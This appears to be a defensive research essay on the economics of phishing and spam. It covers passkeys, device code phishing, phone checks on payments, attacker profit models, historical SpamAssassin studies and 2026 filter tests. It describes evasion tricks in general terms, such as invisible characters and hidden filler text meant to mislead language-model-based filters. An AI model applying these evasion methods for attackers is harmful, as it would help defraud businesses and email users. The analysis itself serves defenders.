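A password works for anyone who types it, and so does a six-digit code from a text message if a fake site passes it on to the real one quickly enough. When someone sets up a passkey or hardware security key, the device instead creates two linked cryptographic keys, gives the public one to the website and keeps the private one. At each login, the website sends a new random challenge. The device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the web address the browser is actually visiting, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

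On a fake bank site, the browser finds no passkey for that address, so it has nothing to hand over. Even if an attacker obtained a signature, it would be tied to the wrong address and valid for only one challenge. The customer can believe the lure completely without losing the account. The payoff argument supports this kind of defense, which reduces what an attacker earns from a stolen login to zero.

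A passkey makes a lure worth less only if the customer's password has stopped working. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports that 5 billion passkeys are in use, but that passwords remain widely used alongside them. If 75% of a bank's customers have a passkey but every customer can still log in with a password, a fake site can ask for the password and earn almost as much as before. If passwords stopped working for a third of all customers, the site's earnings would fall by about a third.

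The adoption figures are therefore encouraging, but it is hard to tell from them how much protection passkeys provide. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind the standard, surveyed 11,000 consumers and 1,400 business decision-makers in ten countries. It found that 75% of consumers had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts. Among organisations, 68% were deploying, piloting or rolling out passkeys for staff, which could mean anything from a small trial to the whole workforce. The total number of passkeys was about 3 billion in 2025, according to Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (2025). That figure covered consumer accounts, while the 2026 figure also includes workplaces, so some of the growth may come from the broader count.

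A passkey's security also depends on its type. Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication* reports that businesses mostly choose passkeys tied to one piece of hardware, while consumers mostly choose ones that sync between devices. A synced passkey is convenient for someone who loses a phone, but it is only as safe as the online account that syncs it.

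Attackers can also bypass the login. After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a token that keeps the user signed in. Malicious software that copies this token from the victim's computer can let an attacker in without a password or passkey.

Attackers can also get a victim to approve the attacker's device. Some services let a device without a proper keyboard, such as a television, sign in by displaying a short code that the owner types into a web page on a phone. In device code phishing, the attacker starts such a sign-in and sends the code to the victim in a lure. Taiwo and Dubree explain in *The New Hotness in Phishing* (2026) that the victim then signs in on a genuine Microsoft page and approves genuine security prompts. According to Microsoft, this authorises the attacker's session without exposing any credentials.

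A passkey checks that the web address is right, and in device code phishing it is. The technique therefore defeats even passkeys and hardware keys, according to Brandefense's *Device-Code Phishing* (2026). Brandefense sells security services, but its conclusion follows from how the attack works. Companies can turn off device code sign-in for people who don't need it, which probably includes most office staff. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns Of New AI-Powered Phishing Campaign That Bypasses MFA* reports that Microsoft recommends restricting it. All device code lures sent to those people then fail, just as password lures fail against people who use passkeys.

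### Phoning before paying

Business email compromise doesn't need a stolen login, because the fraudster only has to persuade the accounts department to send a supplier's next payment to a new bank account. The usual defense is to confirm the change through a second channel. Before paying, an employee phones the supplier on a number the company already had, not one from the email.

Suppose a fraudulent invoice is for $50,000. An ordinary lure succeeds once in 1,000 emails and the best lure once in 250, so they earn the attacker an average of $50 and $200 per email. An attacker who finds the best lure therefore gains $150 per email. If employees call to verify the invoice 95% of the time, and the call always exposes the fraud, the averages fall to $2.50 and $10, and the gain from finding the best lure falls to $7.50 per email.

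This works only if employees are equally likely to skip the call for every lure, and attackers would look for lures that make skipping more likely. An attacker posing as the chief executive might demand secrecy or insist that the money go out within the hour. A lure that made employees skip the call 50% of the time instead of 5% would earn ten times as much, all else equal, and testing would be well worth the trouble again. A company can prevent this by having its payment software refuse any new account until a second person has recorded the call.

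Exemptions for small payments also leave a gap. If the rule applies only above $10,000, a fraudster can ask for $9,900. The two lures would then earn about $10 and $40 per email, so knowing which is better would be worth about $30.

Calling the supplier to confirm the change is also safer than relying on an incoming call. A fraudster who can imitate the supplier's voice may phone the company, but can't easily answer the supplier's own phone. Confirming by email is much weaker, because the fraudster may control the supplier's mailbox.

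The case for payment checks rests on this arithmetic, not on trials like those of staff training. A company could run its own trial by sending accounts staff harmless fake requests, marking a random half urgent, and counting how often staff phone to confirm each kind.

### What attackers earn

How much a cut in payoffs hurts an attacker depends on how much the attacker was earning. Heiding and colleagues model the expected profit from one phishing email as

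*m* × *p* × *q* − *w* × *t* − *C*

where *m* is the money from a successful phish, *p* is the click rate, *q* is the share of clicks that lead to a success, *t* is the time spent on the email, *w* is what that time is worth in an ordinary job, and *C* covers sending costs and computing.

Their estimate that AI makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable depends heavily on *q*, the share of clicks that succeed. Valuing time at the global average wage, they estimate that if 2.35% of clicks succeed, an expert writing by hand makes $1.20 an hour more than an ordinary job pays and the AI tool makes $98, a ratio of about 80. If 7.9% succeed, the profits are $9.40 and $342, a ratio of about 36. If 0.6% succeed, the expert loses money, so the ratio is meaningless. These ratios are unstable because the profit from writing by hand is so close to zero.

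The dollar figures are more useful, but they leave out the work that follows a click. Suppose each victim takes five hours to exploit, perhaps because the attacker has to move money through other people's accounts. The AI tool's profit then falls from $98 an hour to about $19. At the average American wage and the lowest success rate, the tool loses $11 an hour even without this extra work.

The table uses the same model to show how many people an attacker must email, as the payoff falls, to recover the roughly $16,000 cost of building the tool. It assumes the global average wage and the 2.35% success rate.

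| Money from each successful phish | Targets needed at a 54% click rate | Targets needed at a 10% click rate |
|---|---|---|
| $136 | 9,900 | 69,000 |
| $68 | 21,000 | 223,000 |
| $34 | 47,000 | Never recovers the cost |

At the 54% click rate from Heiding's volunteers, halving the payoff roughly doubles the number of targets an attacker needs to break even. At the 10% rate from Braunschweig, it more than triples that number, and halving the payoff again makes phishing unprofitable. Lowering payoffs therefore works best against attackers who are already close to breaking even.

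These figures assume one minute of human work per email. If software does everything, an attacker with the 10% click rate and the $34 payoff still makes about three cents per email. Automation lets attackers profit from payoffs that used to be too low.

The least certain number is *q*, because Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimates for phishing. Kanich and colleagues took some real measurements from the Storm botnet, although they are from 2008 and concern spam. Of the people who visited the pharmacy site, 0.27% tried to buy something, less than half the lowest rate in the model. Two other campaigns, one with fake electronic postcards and one for April Fools' Day, tried to get visitors to download and run a program. In both, 8.3% did, slightly above the model's highest rate. The success rate can evidently vary about thirtyfold depending on what a site asks visitors to do.

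Such campaigns had to send enormous numbers of emails. The pharmacy campaign made one sale for every 12.4 million emails, and the other two got one person to run the program for every 265,000 and 178,000 emails respectively. Kanich and colleagues controlled only about 1.5% of the botnet's traffic, so they scaled up the $2,731.88 in sales they recorded and estimated that the whole operation would bring in about $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. Roughly half would probably go to the pharmacy programme that supplied the goods, leaving $1.75 million. The researchers warn against applying their rates to other campaigns, and with only 28 sales, chance alone could make the true figure a third lower or 40% higher.

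The botnet's owners probably had few costs besides paying a few programmers. If three programmers cost $450,000 a year, defenders would have had to cut the owners' income by about three-quarters to make the business fail. Even so, Kanich and colleagues thought margins might be thin enough to make spammers vulnerable to new defenses.

### When attackers change routes

When defenders block one way of profiting from a click, attackers can switch to the next most profitable one, so they lose only the difference between the two. Suppose a click is worth $3.20 to an attacker who steals passwords and $2.50 to one who uses device codes. If everyone replaces passwords with passkeys, the attacker can use device codes and still earn $2.50 per click.

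Attackers have been changing methods. ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, reported in April that device code phishing had risen 37-fold that year and that researchers had identified at least 11 kits for it. Proofpoint, a security company, attributes the shift to organisations getting better at stopping phishing that targets conventional two-step logins.

That explanation is plausible, but better defenses may not be the only cause. Proofpoint observes that many device code tools are nearly identical, perhaps because criminals copied public ones or generated them with similar prompts. If language models made such tools easy to build, attackers might have adopted them even without better defenses. A 37-fold rise is hard to interpret without the starting number. These reports show that attackers can switch methods quickly, but without earnings figures they can't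 show whether the switch made up for what the attackers had lost.

Attackers can also try to make more from each victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) values an attack as the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, and argues that language models give criminals new ways to profit. An attacker who loses half the accounts can make the same total profit by earning twice as much from each of the rest. In the device code campaign, Microsoft saw intruders use automated profiling to find people in finance and executive roles, whose mailboxes are likely to contain invoices and payment instructions.

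This is a reason to put some defenses at the point of payment. A fraudster may reach the accounts department through a stolen password, a device code or a fake supplier's address, but someone still has to approve the payment. A phone check at that point makes all three routes less profitable, while passkeys affect only the first. The phone check does nothing against an intruder who wants to steal research or threaten to publish private emails.

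Attackers who change routes also have to relearn which lures work. A lure that persuades people to type a password may not persuade them to enter a code, and the attacker has to send new test emails to find out. Some of what they learned before still applies, since a request that seems to come from a supervisor probably works for both. Phishing kit sellers can also do the testing once for many customers, so switching may take an individual attacker very little work.

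## What the spam record shows about the speed of adaptation

Attackers can switch to a profitable new method within months, as the spread of device code phishing suggests. It is harder to find out how fast they usually react to a filter, and the longest relevant record covers ordinary spam. Most spam sells something rather than stealing passwords, but its senders face the same filters and have similar reasons to get past them.

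SpamAssassin, the free filter that Josten and Weis tested, suits this kind of study because much of it consists of published rules. Each rule looks for one feature of a message, such as a subject line in capitals, and carries a score. The filter adds up the scores of the rules a message matches and, by default, marks it as spam if the total reaches 5. The scores are published too, so a spammer can privately test a draft against each new release and remove whatever raises its score. If spammers learn quickly, a new rule should match much less spam within weeks of its release.

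Suppose a trick appears in 20% of spam when a rule against it comes out. If every spammer tests against the new release and drops the trick within a month, the rule will then match almost nothing. If only a tenth of the spammers still using the trick drop it each month, the rule will still match about 5.6% of spam a year later. The speed at which a rule's match rate falls is therefore a rough measure of how fast spammers adapt.

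### Six filters and twelve years of spam

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six SpamAssassin releases on 2,223,353 spam messages from March 1998 to February 2010. The messages came from the Spam Archive, a public collection of mail sent to addresses that exist only to attract spam. The researchers turned off every rule that relied on blocklists because they could not recover the lists' contents from the time.

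The rules introduced in each release matched the most spam at around the time of the release and less afterwards. The June 2009 release was the only exception, probably because spammers had had little time to react. Matches for the October 2002 rules declined more slowly than for the others, so spammers kept using some old tricks for a long time.

Guerra and colleagues then asked which release of the filter had the most rules that matched each message. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. They took this as a sign that spammers dropped their 2006 tactics as soon as the filter could detect them.

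Other spammers hardly changed their methods. In 2010, the newest filter release worked best on only 60% of spam, and older releases did better on the rest. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders were using old bulk-mail software or still believed that the old tricks worked.

A release can stop being the best match and still catch most spam, because the best match is only a relative measure. Guerra and colleagues also sorted the messages into four groups by which releases flagged them. The last column of this table is the average of their detection rates, weighted by the size of each group. The third column comes from their counts of the rules that developers removed.

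| Release | Rules | Share of the previous release's rules removed | Share of the whole archive flagged as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 655 | – | 30% |
| July 2003 | 591 | 53% | 39% |
| June 2004 | 463 | 53% | 35% |
| June 2005 | 500 | 26% | 44% |
| January 2007 | 636 | 46% | 80% |
| June 2009 | 475 | 40% | 87% |

The free filter's January 2007 release flagged about 80% of the archive from message content alone. Releases up to 2005 had mostly missed one of the four groups, which made up 36% of the messages, but the 2007 release caught virtually all of it. Spammers kept sending this kind of spam, and in 2010 it still made up almost half of the total.

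Another group, 12% of the messages, got past every SpamAssassin release except the last. It made up less than 10% of each year's spam until 2007, when its share began to grow, so some senders did move to methods that the newest filter missed. Defenders were also slow to adapt, since SpamAssassin had no good rules for this group until June 2009.

The removed rules show a similar pattern. Developers removed 53% of the October 2002 rules in nine months, but took 29 months to remove 40% of the January 2007 rules. At a steady rate, that is about 8% of rules a month in the early period and under 2% in the later one. If spammers had been adapting faster and faster, we would expect the removal rate to rise. This is weak evidence, however, because developers also remove rules that duplicate others or flag genuine mail.

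### Tricks that died out and tricks that survived

Pu and Webb (2006) used SpamAssassin's tests to track individual techniques through a large spam archive. They called a technique extinct if its use fell to zero or nearly zero during the study, and coexisting with filters if spammers still used it steadily at the end. Irwin and Friedman report in *Spam Construction Trends* that 236 of the 495 techniques (48%) went extinct and 64 (13%) coexisted. The other 195 rose and fell too erratically to fit either label.

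Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages they had collected between 2003 and 2007. Again, about half of the techniques went extinct, but 31% coexisted. The two studies are hard to compare because Pu and Webb didn't publish their method of sorting techniques, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. Their method also counted a technique as extinct if it had hardly ever appeared, which probably makes extinction look more common than it was.

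Some spam techniques became much less common after a rule against them appeared. According to Guerra and colleagues, subject lines written entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam before the rule to 1% afterwards, and invalid dates fell from 23% to 4%. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after SpamAssassin began checking for them, and their use dropped only after 2008.

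Spammers used to hide words from filters by scattering formatting code through them, but this became much less common after the end of 2003. Pu and Webb credited filters with the decline. Guerra and colleagues agree, because SpamAssassin's rules against the trick first appeared in the 2004 release. The decline had already begun by then, so those rules can't have started it, though other filters may have.

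### Drift or reaction

Filter rules could become less effective after release even if no spammer ever looked at a filter. Developers write rules from the spam they already have, so the rules fit the recent past best. In the data from Guerra and colleagues, every release after the first performed best on spam from the year before it came out. Developers also tend to write rules for tricks that are unusually common at the time, and those tricks are more likely to become rarer than more common.

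Spam changes for many reasons besides filters. Fawcett describes a flood of spam in April 2003 advertising playing cards that showed "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon ended, so a rule that detected spam by the words peculiar to it would have become useless within months.

The fall from 65% to under 30% is especially uncertain. Wang, Irani and Pu (2014), in *Is Email Business Dying?*, studied the same archive up to 2013 and found a spike in volume in 2006. The archive's owner attributed the spike to one trap that accepted mail to any address at its domain. The trap drew more and more spam, mostly duplicates, and he disabled it after 2006. Its removal may therefore explain some of the change between 2006 and 2007.

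Spam in 2006 was also atypical. In Microsoft's *Today is my 8-year anniversary of fighting spam* (2012), a former spam analyst recalls a huge outbreak in 2006 of messages that put their text in a picture. Most filters later adapted, and image spam became much less popular. This fits the idea that spammers abandon what filters catch, but image spam was unusually visible and drew an unusually strong response.

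A better test follows a single rule from before anyone could have reacted to it. Mason (2005), a SpamAssassin developer, did this in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* for a rule that detected a certain pattern in the separators between a message's parts. The rule matched 17.5% of a large spam collection and no genuine mail. A contributor proposed it on May 15, 2004, and it entered the public source code the next day, but ordinary users did not get it until a release in mid-September.

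If spammers had been reading the source code, the rule should have weakened in late May 2004, when it became public. It held roughly steady for the four months before the release. It declined a little more after that, but was still catching a good share of spam in May 2005. Mason chose this rule to show that very successful rules can last, so it isn't typical, but it does show that at least some spammers ignored a public warning about their own software for a year.

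Mason guessed at two reasons. Many spammers may have been using pirated copies of bulk-mail programs, so they couldn't get updates. SpamAssassin may also have been a minor target because it protected far fewer potential victims than the filter at AOL, then a huge email provider.

An earlier analysis reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Sullivan (2003), in *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group*, a message to an anti-spam research list, reported on about 2,500 spam messages collected over two and a half years. Sullivan wrote that spam changed, but "*very* slowly", with long stable periods and occasional bursts. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary of the later write-up, Sullivan reduced the SpamAssassin results to two combined measures. One stayed constant over time and accounted for 70% of the information in the data, while the other changed and accounted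 for 16%.

This is limited evidence that spam changed slowly. Juntunen (2004) told a developers' mailing list that the messages came from one personal collection, which by then held about 12,000. The method also used only one filter's rules, so it would have missed any new trick those rules didn't cover. But Guerra and colleagues also suspect that spam changed more slowly before 2002, a time that overlaps with the period studied here.

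The subjects of spam changed at a moderate pace as well. Wang and colleagues sorted the archive into ten topics, such as medical products and account information. "Business news" was the leading topic until 2004. The leading topic then changed 11 times by 2013, about once every ten months. A topic is broader than a pretext, but this somewhat supports the idea that a lure's subject lasts longer than its wording.

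### What trap mail leaves out

A message that matched a SpamAssassin rule may still have been delivered. One rule rarely scores high enough to block a message by itself, users can change the threshold, and most people's mail went through other filters. A trick that looks self-defeating in the archive may have worked well against the provider the spammer was targeting.

The traps also select for careless senders. A trap address never clicks or buys anything, so a sender who drops unresponsive addresses will eventually stop emailing it. Of the two hypothetical attackers with 1,000 variants, Mara, who reads her logs, would be more likely to disappear from the archive, while Niko would stay in it for years. The record may therefore show how slowly the worst-informed senders adapt.

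In 2003, the difference between mail sent to spam traps and mail sent to real people may not have mattered much for bulk mail. Sullivan's group compared large samples of spam from different sources and found that everyone got "pretty much the same spam", with targeted messages making up a tiny share. The difference matters more now that a language model can write to each recipient individually, because a trap has no employer, colleagues or conference papers for the model to mention.

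Even when a trick disappears, this doesn't show that senders tested it. Suppose half of all spam uses a trick that filters have begun to catch. Each month, a tenth of the senders who use it go out of business, while all other senders carry on as before. After a year, the trick's share of spam will have fallen from 50% to about 22%, even though no sender has changed a message or looked at a log.

The curve would look the same whether senders adapt to feedback or fail, but false feedback can mislead only the senders who read it. If the change comes from senders failing, defenders should concentrate on making the old methods unprofitable.

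The spam record shows that easy testing isn't enough to make senders adapt quickly. SpamAssassin was free, its rules were public, and spammers could test against it without risk of exposure. If ease of testing determined the speed of adaptation, they should have escaped it within weeks. Many didn't bother, perhaps because it protected few of their intended victims. Spammers have more to gain from getting past a large provider's filters, but we can't tell from the archive how quickly they adapted to those.

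### Filters in September 2026

Virus Bulletin, a testing organisation, regularly runs email security products against streams of wanted and unwanted mail. Răileanu and Luca (2026) report the results of the September round in *VBSpam email security comparative review*. Ten full products and one open-source filter took part publicly, and nine of the full products earned an award. Bitdefender's filter caught 99.994% of spam and 99.970% of phishing emails, and blocked no genuine mail.

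The filter's catch rates barely changed over the preceding year. It missed 8 spam messages per 100,000 in December (Virus Bulletin, 2025), 21 in March (Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review*, 2026), 18 in June (Virus Bulletin, 2026) and 6 in September. It missed 60 phishing messages per 100,000 in both March and June, and 30 in September. If language models were helping bulk senders adapt faster than this filter, its misses should have been climbing.

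Other products varied much more. Coro's filter caught only 92.759% of spam in March, letting through about 345 times as much as Bitdefender's, but it earned awards in June and September. Getting a message past one filter is weak evidence that it would get past the others.

These rates may well differ from those in a typical office. Half of the products in the September test took part privately, and Virus Bulletin doesn't publish their results. At least some of the spam comes from trap networks, so the test probably contains few lures written for a particular person. A filter can be excellent at catching bulk mail and still miss almost all such lures, as the university filter in Braunschweig did.

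The difficult cases have changed less than one might expect. Before ChatGPT existed, Răileanu and Luca (September 2021) found in *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review* that filters performed well but had trouble with phishing in languages other than English and with short malware campaigns. The three hard examples they chose to describe in 2026 were in Dutch, German and Romanian. Two came from domains that passed the standard sender checks, and all three kept the harmful part behind a link whose destination could look harmless to a scanner.

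### Old tricks in new campaigns

Two large campaigns in 2026 hid text from filters in ways that spammers already knew in the early 2000s. Microsoft (2026) describes one that offered business loans. The senders put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that a filter looking for the word might miss it. On February 8, Microsoft's detector for such characters matched about 21,000 messages, most of them probably harmless. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million.

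Volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on February 26. By late March, weekday volume had fallen by about 80%, and it dropped sharply again after May 15. The campaign began before the trick appeared and continued after it was gone.

This may be a short cycle compared with the years in the SpamAssassin record, but the trick seems to have been a poor one from the start. Microsoft says other parts of its system, which looked at things like the sender, the links and the domain's reputation, flagged more than 99% of the messages. The hidden characters even made the messages easier to spot, because genuine mail rarely contains them.

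The senders were also in a good position to learn that their trick did little against Microsoft's filter. They used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service that routes links through its own servers to count clicks. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) connects the mailing to an earlier operation in which, according to the security company Fortra, attackers used the service's AI features to vary their emails' design and content. So the senders had variants and probably had click data, yet they used the trick for 95 days.

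The senders may not have been comparing results, or the trick may have worked against other companies' filters or on the remaining messages at Microsoft, which could have numbered up to about 24,000 on the busiest day. The outside data can't distinguish between these explanations. ActiveCampaign could come closer to an answer by comparing clicks on messages with and without the hidden characters, then checking which kind each account sent more of afterwards.

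The other campaign promised gift cards and reward points. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million such emails between April and July. Each contained a large amount of hidden, harmless text, which diluted the suspicious words in the visible part. Fawcett described spammers padding their messages with ordinary words in much the same way more than 20 years ago.

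According to Barracuda, hiding text in a message is useful to spammers again because some filters now use language models, which may read the underlying code without knowing which parts the recipient can't see. Guerra and colleagues noticed a similar return to older methods in 2010, when they found that spam that a filter's 2007 release detected best had become more common again. They suspected that spammers had realised the newer release was worse at catching it, and proposed running old and new filters together.

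Barracuda also argues that AI makes the hidden filler free and different in every email, so that the emails become "impossible to track". That goes too far, because a filter can still check whether an email's code contains text that the reader never sees, whatever the wording.

### Do language models shorten the cycle?

Language models shorten the time it takes to write a replacement for a blocked message, which is one part of the phase that Facebook's engineers wanted to prolong. Whether the whole phase gets shorter depends on how long the other parts take.

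Suppose a spammer needs a day to notice that a filter is blocking a message and a day to rewrite it. The new version then takes 30 days to reach everyone who uses the same spamming software, because they have to install an update. The whole change takes 32 days. If a language model makes the rewriting instant, it still takes 31. If the seller instead runs the software as an online service and can update every customer within a day, the change takes three days, even with a human writer.

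Mason's guess about pirated software suggests this kind of delay mattered in 2005. Services that rent out phishing tools could remove that delay, so they may affect the speed of adaptation more than the quality of the text does. The example takes two days with both the service and the model.

The figures that security companies usually publish don't measure how quickly attackers or defenders adapt. The share of spam written by language models doesn't show how soon senders replaced their messages. Catch rates depend on the speed of both sides, so a steady rate could mean that neither has sped up or that both have.

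Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) tracks emails linked to Tycoon2FA, a phishing kit whose infrastructure Microsoft disrupted in early March. These emails fell from a monthly average of 15.1 million in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June, which Microsoft calls a 92% decline since the operation began. But the monthly changes it reports imply that volume had already fallen to about 8.7 million in February, so the decline since the operation is closer to 86%.

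Either way, the kit hadn't recovered after almost four months, even though its operators could have used a language model to rewrite anything they liked. Its customers may have moved to other kits, though, which would look like a success for defenders in data that tracks only one kit. Data that tracks the people behind the emails would be better, but it is much harder to compile.

The most useful measurement would be the half-life of a filter rule, the time until it matches half as much spam as it did at first. Researchers could start by repeating Guerra and colleagues' analysis with SpamAssassin releases and trap mail from before and after ChatGPT's launch. This would take little effort, but it would still miss senders who avoid traps and fail to separate spammers' reactions to filters from other changes in spam.

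A large mail provider could separate drift from reaction with an experiment. Its engineers could write 100 new spam rules in the same month, enforce 50 chosen at random, and run the other 50 silently, recording matches without affecting delivery. Spammers can react only to the enforced rules, so the decline in matches for the silent rules would measure drift. If matches halve every two months for the enforced rules and every six months for the silent ones, reaction alone would have halved them in three months.

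The silent rules would let through some spam that other parts of the filter miss, but judging by Microsoft's figure of 99%, the amount might be small. The provider should count matches on all incoming mail, including what its other defenses block. Otherwise it would mistake tricks that another filter catches first for tricks that senders have given up. It would also need many rules, because one large campaign starting or stopping can dominate the result for any single rule.

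One such experiment would show how quickly senders react today. To find out whether language models have shortened the cycle, the provider would also need a half-life from before 2022, which it may be able to calculate if it kept records of how often its old rules matched. Those records wouldn't include silent rules for comparison, but a drop in half-life from a year to a month would be hard to attribute to drift. Providers could publish half-lives averaged over many retired rules, since attackers would learn almost nothing about the current filter from them.
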